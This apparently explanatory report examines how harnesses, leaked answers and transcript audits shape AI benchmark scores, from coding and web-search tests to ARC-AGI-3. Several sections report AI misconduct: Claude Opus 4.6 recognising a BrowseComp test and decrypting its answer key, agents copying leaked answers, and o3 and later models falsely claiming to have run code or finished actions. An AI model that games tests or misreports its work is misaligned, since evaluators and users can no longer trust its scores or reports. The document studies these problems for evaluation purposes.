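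Public leaderboards provide less controlled comparisons. Epoch AI reports that switching harness on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues read these figures as percentage points. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, they cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Both scores come from a leaderboard published by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

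Opus 4.5's difference of 9.5 points is about twice the spread between the six leading models in SEAL, which scored from 41.0% to 45.9%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public harnesses come from different teams with different engineering budgets. The 9.5 points therefore can't be traced to any one feature of Claude Code.

### What minimal harnesses leave out

Evaluators who want to compare models often choose a minimal harness. Epoch AI suggests mini-SWE-agent for this purpose, the harness used for the SWE-bench team's shell-only leaderboard. It recommends a leading product such as Claude Code to measure the most a model can do. It also warns that adjusting the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

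A minimal harness lowers some models' scores much more than others'. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, with OpenCode using ten open-weight models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the weakest Qwen model scored 6.0 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and the strongest scored 2.7 points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest DeepSeek model, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks.

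The narrowing for Qwen amounts to only ten tasks, so chance could explain it. But Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had less room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain its smaller gain. OpenHands gained 29% of the points that the older model was missing with mini-SWE-agent, and only 16% of those that the newer model was missing.

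The minimal harness did much worse on ProgramBench, which asks the model to rebuild a whole program from scratch. Hu and colleagues ran two models on all 200 tasks. They also built NanoHarness, which adds five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | NanoHarness | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88% | 50.25% | 51.68% | 52.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.14% | 51.35% | 52.48% | 52.76% |

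Adding the components one at a time showed which helped. Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the scores by 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Helper agents with their own instructions studied the original program's behaviour and compared the new version with it. These agents raised the scores by 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek, but Hu and colleagues designed them for ProgramBench, so the gain may not carry over to other work. More general helpers for design, coding and testing lowered both models' scores.

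Compaction lowered the scores too, by 4.9 points for Qwen and 3.9 for DeepSeek, while cutting prompt tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortened history left out requirements the model needed later. With compaction, Qwen also took 41% fewer steps and DeepSeek took 62% fewer. The models may have stopped early because they no longer saw what remained, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

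A richer harness doesn't help every model. In a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Removing tools can also help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the software company Vercel cut the number of tools from 15 to 2.

A minimal harness can also put some models at a disadvantage. Mini-SWE-agent limited the Qwen models to roughly one tool call per step on SWE-bench Pro, whereas Qwen3.7-Max made about two per step in OpenCode. A model that benefits from making several calls at once can't do so in the minimal harness, so a ranking made there may not hold in a product.

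### Why the studies disagree

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 18 models, and concluded that harnesses explain more of the variance than models do. Starace cites two 2026 studies that report that harnesses matter less. Ndzomga studied 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, and found that changing the harness made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of agents stable. Gringras studied six frontier models and found that harnesses had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

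The studies disagree partly because they compared different harnesses. On ProgramBench, switching from OpenCode to Claude Code changed two models' scores by less than a point, while switching from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code raised the same models' scores by 7.6 and 9.5 points. Vats and Golev found small differences in pass rates among three well-developed coding agents, while Zhang and colleagues found larger differences when they included a harness without basic safeguards. Many comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are between a harness designed for the task and a general-purpose one that, as Gundlach and colleagues explain, requires the model to write Python for every action.

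Shares of variance depend just as much on the range of models tested. In Starace's Level 2 results without the faulty attempts, models account for about 75% of the variance, harnesses for 13% and the interaction for the rest. Dropping Haiku 4.5 reduces the models' share to 24% and raises the harnesses' share to 54%, because Haiku is much weaker than the other four models. If the faulty attempts are instead counted as wrong, models account for more variance than harnesses with or without Haiku, partly because the faults lowered only the Claude models' scores.

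The range of models may also explain why Ndzomga found stable rankings. When models differ widely in ability, a harness can move every score by several points without changing the order. Zhang and colleagues chose models that scored within a few points of one another, so small interactions between model and harness were enough to reverse their rankings.

The harness affects scores more on some tasks than on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.6 points from OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro and 7.3 on ProgramBench. In Starace's tests, Opus's scores differed between harnesses by 3 points on GAIA Level 1 and 28 on Level 2, again excluding the faulty attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that repair tasks usually involve a few small edits and follow a familiar routine, which models may have practised in training. Rebuilding a program takes much longer and offers many ways to go wrong. But difficulty alone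 doesn't predict the gap between harnesses, since GPT-5.5's was almost the same on both GAIA levels, at 4 and 6 points.

Harnesses matter less to stronger models on some tasks and more on others. Epoch AI says harnesses have an especially large effect on weaker models, and the results on software repair support this. Starace predicted the same for GAIA before collecting any data. Among the Claude models, the prediction held on Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. On ProgramBench, the newest models gained the most from a complex harness. A stronger model may need less help with a task it can nearly do alone, but make better use of help on one that is still hard.

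The choice of outcome measure also explains a good deal of the difference between the studies' findings. Vats and Golev's harnesses had nearly the same pass rates but very different token costs. Gundlach and colleagues' claim is about performance at a given price. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of the run, which together explained 52% of the variance. Adding the names of the harnesses improved the prediction more than adding the names of the models.

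That comparison controls for price, which already accounts for some of the difference between models because stronger models usually cost more. A harness that achieves the same accuracy at a tenth of the cost also counts as a large improvement, though it wouldn't change an ordinary leaderboard score. In the most extreme cases, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised harness matched the general-purpose one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Their result is useful to someone choosing an agent on a budget, but it doesn't show that harnesses affect accuracy more than models do.

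They also transformed the scores with the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. A harness that adds a few points to an already high score therefore affects the result more than it would if they had analyzed plain percentages.

### A better harness or a more familiar one

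A crossed design can measure how much a harness helps each model, but not why it helps. The harness may be well designed, or the model may have been trained in it or a very similar one. Developers of closed models rarely disclose which harness they used for training, so outside researchers usually don't know how closely it matches the ones they test.

In the invented example, suppose model A's developer had trained it in harness 2. Of A's 15-point gain, 3 points might then come from the harness's better design, which also gives B 3 points, and 12 from A's familiarity with the harness. The scores would be the same if A had never encountered harness 2, but the 12 points would then mean that A makes better use of the harness's features than B does.

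The same uncertainty applies to Opus 4.5's 9.5-point advantage in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt Claude Code to Claude's strengths. They observed exceptionally high scores for that combination on CORE-Bench Hard, but say their analysis can't establish that joint development caused them. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks models from many companies in OpenCode, rather than Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, because a developer's own harness might favour its own models.

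Hu and colleagues' results suggest that Claude Code's advantage doesn't come only from a model's familiarity with it. Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which other companies developed, both got their highest ProgramBench scores with Claude Code. But its lead over OpenCode was under a point, and those companies could have included Claude Code or something similar in training.

Tools can cause the same confusion. In Starace's second and third harnesses, each model could use its own developer's search service where one was available, while ReAct gave every model the same browser. The Claude models' large gains over ReAct may have come from a better way to search or from a tool they had practised with. The format of a request can also matter. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one that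 many harnesses use. The standard interface may omit a feature the model needs or present the conversation in a form the model rarely saw in training.

Researchers could separate the effect of a harness's design from the effect of a model's familiarity with it by training two copies of an open model, each in a different harness, and testing both copies in both harnesses. If both copies did better in the same harness, its design would be the likely reason, but if each did better in the harness it had trained in, the likely reason would be familiarity. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, but they could try a cruder test by renaming a harness's tools and rearranging its call format without changing what the tools do. A large fall in the score would suggest that the model had depended on the familiar names and format.

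## What transcripts show: answers found online and code never run

Running one model in several harnesses shows how much its score changes, but a score reflects only whether each answer was right. A model with a search engine gets the same credit whether it worked an answer out, remembered it, pieced it together from several pages or copied it from a website that reproduces the test. To tell these apart, evaluators read the transcript, which records what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned.

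### How an audit works

The harness logs each tool call and its result in the transcript, so the log is good evidence that a program ran or that a page reached the model. The model's own account is weaker evidence, because a model can write that it checked a result when it didn't. Auditors therefore usually start with the log, looking at which queries the model sent, which pages it opened, and whether any page it opened before answering contained the answer.

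A benchmark can produce thousands of transcripts, so auditors use software to pick out the ones worth reading. Simple programs search web addresses and page text for known patterns, and a language model can look for problems that are harder to define in advance. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps users find faulty tasks, mistakes in the harness and unexpected behaviour in agents' transcripts.

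People then check some of the results to measure precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the software flags. They can measure precision by reading only the flagged transcripts, but measuring recall also requires reading transcripts that the software passed, which takes much longer.

### Finding the answers by searching

Search-time contamination occurs when a model finds a benchmark's questions or answers online during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for it in medical benchmarks, because exam-preparation sites and forums copy medical questions widely. They distinguish three levels and used a different detector for each:

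- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include an address that seems to lead to a benchmark or a site with exam questions. A program compared each address with a list of patterns, such as the names of benchmarks and data-hosting sites.
- **Question context:** a page that the agent opens contains the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer. A program found the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, and divided its length by the length of the question.
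- **Explicit answer:** the page contains both the question and the right answer. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro judged this, with instructions to require long verbatim passages from the question. A similar question about a different patient did not count.

People checked the explicit-answer detector on two benchmarks. On MedQA, about 95% of the flagged cases were real. On 160 questions from Medbullets, all the flagged cases were real, and the detector caught 83% of the cases that people had found. The 83% figure is uncertain because it is based on a dozen cases at most.

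Most of the tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open model trained for web research, because its full transcripts are available. The table shows the share of all questions in which each kind of leak occurred. One question can count in several columns. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Questions | Benchmark metadata | Question context | Explicit answer | Score without search | Score with search |
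|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

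The metadata column is a poor measure of cheating. The list of patterns includes the words "test" and "question", so the web address of an article about a blood test could match. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with a metadata match than on the others. This may be because harder questions lead to longer searches, which give more chances of a match.

Explicit answers matter more. The agent found answers online to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. It got about 95% of those questions right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaked answers account for only about 2.5 of the 15 points the agent gained from search.

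Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without a metadata match. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them could have added at most 2 points. Most of the remaining difference comes from questions where the only sign of a leak was a suspicious web address. The agent answered 18 of those 66 questions correctly, compared with 16 of the 77 without a match. Chance could easily produce that difference.

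In one transcript, the agent was working through a clinical question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that gave the answer, and it abandoned its own reasoning. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time when it found a leaked answer and 90% of the time one turn later. But Wang and colleagues count turns without a provisional answer as wrong, and the agent can answer 89% of MedQA questions correctly without search. Much of the jump therefore probably comes from the agent committing to an answer for the first time.

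Commercial research products return an answer, a summary and a list of visited pages, but not the full sequence of queries and reasoning, so Wang and colleagues compared the visited pages with the questions and checked the matches by hand. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, and Step Deep Research did so for 9. But Gemini scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so frequent leaks may add little to a score if the model already knows most of the answers.

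A third product, Valyu, visited no such pages for MedQA, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as the research database PubMed. But when Wang and colleagues gave it questions written from PubMed abstracts, it found leaked answers to most of them. They report the rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another. Restricting a search engine to reputable sources is little protection if the test's author used them too.

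### Searching for what the model already knows

An agent that never opens a leaked page can still score well on a search test without discovering much. It may already suspect the answer from its training and search to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) calls this intrinsic knowledge dependence and tests for it on BrowseComp, the benchmark of obscure online facts.

The simplest test removed the tools. Without search, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. Across six models and four benchmarks, this share ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. Some of these answers may have leaked into the training data, but a model can also answer a new question by combining facts it learned from ordinary pages.

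The next test used BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed set of documents, labelled by whether they help to answer each question. With the helpful documents removed, the models' searches returned only irrelevant or misleading text. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, compared with 26.1% without any tools. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with search.

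*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as evidence that agents use search to confirm their guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. That is plausible, but the misleading documents looked relevant and may have drawn the models towards wrong answers. A model may also have declined to give an answer it couldn't support, which would lower its score but might be what a user wants. Kumar and colleagues found a much smaller loss, 6 points, when they gave a model irrelevant passages on questions it could answer from memory.

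The transcripts offer some support for the confirmation theory. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The first result is the weaker evidence, because good human researchers also form guesses and search for them.

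### What happened with recent questions

*LiveBrowseComp* limits what models could know in advance by asking 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts came from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The designers left out widely reported events because models might quickly learn about them through later training. Reviewers also looked for older pages that would answer each question, and rejected the question if those pages could replace all the recent evidence.

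Every model scored below 2% without tools, so a correct answer with search is good evidence that the model found something it did not know. The table compares scores on the old and new questions for the six models that also took the test with blocked evidence. Scores with search are averages over four attempts. In the column without tools, a question counts as solved if any of the four attempts was right.

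| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, no tools | BrowseComp, with search | *LiveBrowseComp*, with search | Drop with new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

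GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 11 models at 43.2%, down from 72.1% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drops as 25 to 40 points, but in its results they range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

To test whether greater difficulty explained the drop, the designers gave questions from both benchmarks to people who had not written any of them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time, so the new questions were probably no harder for people. The new questions could still be harder for the agents, because all the agents used the same search service and page reader, which may cover recent, obscure pages less well than older ones.

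For every model in the table except MiniMax M2.5, the drop was larger than the share of questions the model could answer without tools, so losing answers it already knew doesn't account for the whole drop. Partial knowledge could explain some of the rest, because a model that can't name a university from memory may still know which country to search in or which candidates to rule out.

The new questions also changed the ranking. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on *LiveBrowseComp*. But the two rankings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, that difference is too small to show that the old ranking is no longer useful.

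BrowseComp scores have since risen further. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no tool-free score for either.

### Blocklists, regrading and fixed collections

Many developers use a blocklist, a list of websites that the search tool may not return or open. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page in an independent online guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources of discussion about the exam in its search tool and page reader. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed all transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong.

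The review is necessary because a blocklist covers only the addresses somebody thought to include. Anthropic's list matched particular strings of characters in an address, according to *Section 8* of the same guide, so a copy of the exam at an address without any of those strings would get through. Broad strings would catch more copies but also block pages a model could legitimately use.

Agents can also create new leaks as they search. Some shopping sites turn search queries into permanent public pages, even when they have no matching products, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. An agent's query may contain parts of the question or a guess at the answer, and a later agent could find the resulting page. Evaluators can't list these pages in advance because the pages don't exist until an agent searches.

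Models also sometimes find leaked answers deliberately. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records an incident in which the model recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp and obtained the answers. Blocking online discussion of a benchmark doesn't prevent this if the model can get the original answer file another way.

Two corrections Anthropic made to Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results show how the treatment of leaks affects a score. In the best single-agent run, a better detector found three leaks that the original review had missed. Anthropic marked all three answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent run, the detector found 11 leaks. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran those questions. The agents still answered 8 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

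If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the second score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Marking a leaked answer wrong may make the score too low, because the model might have found the answer properly. Counting it as correct gives the model credit for copying. Running the question again avoids both problems, but it costs more and works only if the new blocklist blocks every copy.

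With a fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus, every model searches the same documents, so differences in search engines and changes to the live web don't affect the comparison. The designers can also check the collection for leaked answers before the test. Wang and colleagues recommend such isolated environments, along with private test sets and full search transcripts.

A fixed collection doesn't prevent a model from using what it already knows. Without tools, models scored up to 44.5% on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, as the table above shows. A fixed collection also omits parts of real research, such as dealing with pages that won't load or deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar website. A model that searches a fixed collection well may therefore do worse on the open web.

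Recent questions make it less likely that a model remembers the answer or finds it leaked online, but only for a while. A question about a fact from early 2026 no longer tests whether a model can find the answer if the model was trained on data from later that year. The *LiveBrowseComp* questions are also public on Hugging Face, one of the sites that Wang and colleagues' detector treats as a likely source of leaks. Evaluators can avoid these problems by continuing to replace the questions, but then they have to check that each new set is as difficult as the last, because a higher score may otherwise reflect easier questions.

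### Claims about code that never ran

A transcript can also reveal the opposite problem, in which a model without tools claims to have used one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can browse the web and run Python as part of their reasoning, according to their system card. Before o3's release in April 2025, Transluce, which built Docent, tested an early version without those tools and published the results as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*.

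The model often claimed to have run Python code. When users questioned a result, it defended the claim with invented details. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. The researchers found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models of the time.

The researchers suggested several possible causes. Training that rewards only a correct final answer does little to encourage a model to admit that it can't carry out a step. A model that practised with a code interpreter may also go on writing as if it had one. OpenAI's harness also removed the model's private reasoning between turns, so the model had no record to consult when a user asked how it had got an answer. Retaining the reasoning should reduce this last problem. The study did not establish how much each cause contributed, and its results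 describe a model that is now more than a year old.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of newer models for similar behaviour, both at maximum reasoning effort. In the first, the models did coding tasks, and evaluators checked their final responses for misleading statements, including false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks and work still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

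The second test gave the models tasks that would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. A model failed if it didn't acknowledge this in its final message. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Models face a similar situation in tool-free benchmarks, but most benchmarks check only the answer, not whether the model admitted that a tool was missing.

OpenAI's launch announcement says that Astra was about a third as likely as Sol to misstate what it could do or what it had access to. It also gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". These rates differ by about the same factor, so both claims may come from the same test, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do.

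These results all suggest an improvement, but they don't show how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to produce false claims, and it left out the standard instructions that discourage such claims in its products. The system card's text gives only ratios for the coding and search tests, so a tenfold difference could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. Sol and Astra also differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show whether training with tools causes false claims or what reduced them.

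### What this means for tests without tools

False claims to have run code make tool-free accuracy harder to interpret. On the question about primes whose digits add up to a multiple of 7, for example, a model without Python might write a suitable program, say it ran the program and invent a result. A grader would mark the answer wrong, just as it would if the model had tried to do the count and made a mistake. The invented result shows that the model misrepresented its tools, but very little about its arithmetic.

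Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling the model that no tools are available and by removing the tool's description from the prompt, since the description alone lowered accuracy in Ma and colleagues' tests. They could also run the same questions with and without the statement that tools are unavailable. If accuracy is higher with the statement, part of the low score without it came from how the model dealt with the missing tool.

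False claims of tool use are easy to detect in a tool-free run. The harness log contains no calls, so any statement that a program has run or a search has finished is false. A reviewer only has to distinguish such statements from harmless ones, such as a remark that a program "would print" a certain number. When tools are available, the reviewer has to check each claim against the logged calls, because a model may have run one test and then reported that all the tests passed.

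Counting these claims separately also matters because a model gets no accuracy credit for admitting that it can't do a calculation. The admission scores zero, the same as an invented result that is wrong, and an invented result that happens to be right scores higher.

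## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over which configuration to score

A harness can change a model's score even when it offers no tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded to track how close AI comes to human-level general intelligence. The official tests don't allow code execution or web search. In September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The main difference between the two runs was how much of its own earlier work the model could see. Developers and researchers disagree about which figure to treat as the model's score.

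### Unfamiliar games, scored by the number of moves

A player sees a 64-by-64 grid, with each cell in one of 16 colours, and gets no instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the controls are at most five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level.

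People see coloured squares, but the harness sends a model each frame as numbers in text. A model could therefore score low because it has trouble reading the grid, not because it has trouble with the puzzle. ARC Prize rejects this explanation. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when a harness from Duke University supplied a strategy, although the frames still arrived through the same interface. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception governs scores and planning does not. The Claude result shows that a model can play one game from numbers, but the format could still lower scores on others.

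Scores depend on how few actions a model needs. If it finishes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, the level earns

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

which is the official scorer's formula according to *VISTA* (2026). The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. When their number is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two in the middle. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, so a finished level earns at least 4%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action.

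Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1/21 for the first to 6/21 for the last, so a model that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 29%. If it had taken twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 7%.

A typical person scores well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out people who got stuck and the formula heavily penalises slow play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

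ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It doesn't release either set for general use, so other groups usually report results on the public games. ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because developers may have studied them. It also released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

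Nobody can reliably convert a score on the public games into a score on the semi-private ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games materially easier than the rest, while ARC Prize's later testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. The date of a score also matters. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that on 14 April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median, raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15, and republished fifteen games.

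### Two settings that tripled a score

Frontier models initially scored close to zero, with Opus 4.6 leading the first official table at 0.50%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and attributed them to the models. After reviewing 160 replays with the help of coding agents, ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories too quickly, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but never committed to it. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified that its moves had mirrored effects, but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

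GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots. OpenAI examined some of Sol's attempts and found two features of the official harness that could explain the low score:

- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.
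- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see no more than 42 frames. Some games run to hundreds.

OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and messages compacted instead of dropped. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

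OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the settings, so its figures don't show how much each one contributed. It also moved the test to a newer programming interface and measured the context limit in tokens (175,000) instead of characters, though it says the two limits are nearly the same for these grids. The gain is much too large to come from these two changes alone.

The rerun also suggests that lost reasoning may explain some of the behaviour in the May replays. GPT-5.5 reopened questions it had already settled, as a model would be likely to do if it lost its reasoning after every move. ARC Prize observed this behaviour correctly, but the transcripts can't show whether the model would have done the same with its reasoning intact. Lost reasoning is a less plausible explanation for some of the other failures. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game wrongly believing that a click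 teleported its character, and it carried the mistake into the next level.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so 38.3% may overstate how well it would do on the semi-private games.

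In reply, Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses:

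- **Standard:** carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The prompt tells the model that its whole reply will reach the next turn. Private reasoning does not.
- **Provider Adapter:** uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long histories.

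Each score in the table comes from a single run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
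| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were measured at maximum effort in one harness and high effort in the other. At maximum effort in both, the difference is 35.9 points. Effort hardly mattered under the adapter, where the best and worst scores differ by 3.2 points, or less than two games out of 55.

The bottom row suggests that something besides retained reasoning raised the score. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when effort was set to "none". If that setting really stops the model from reasoning privately, the adapter had almost no reasoning to keep, and most of the 61.5-point difference would have to come from how the adapter handles long histories. This is an inference, because ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

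In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. If so, the Standard harness tests both whether a model can solve the game and whether it writes down what it will need later.

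The adapter also cost less at every level of effort. In the 167 cases where Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. These cases come from the public and semi-private sets, out of a total of 480 if ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six levels. The 49% saving therefore covers only games that Astra could solve even with the Standard harness. All twelve semi-private runs cost more than the $10,000 that the testing policy allows for one run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems below that price, according to its notes.

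With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this better-than-human action efficiency but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges making the same comparison and says the fair one is 62.7% against 7.8%. However, its title overstates the harness's role. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra never scored below 96.7% on the semi-private ones. The sets differ, but a gap of that size is very unlikely without a large improvement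 in the model.

### A vendor's 99.95% for Claude Opus 5

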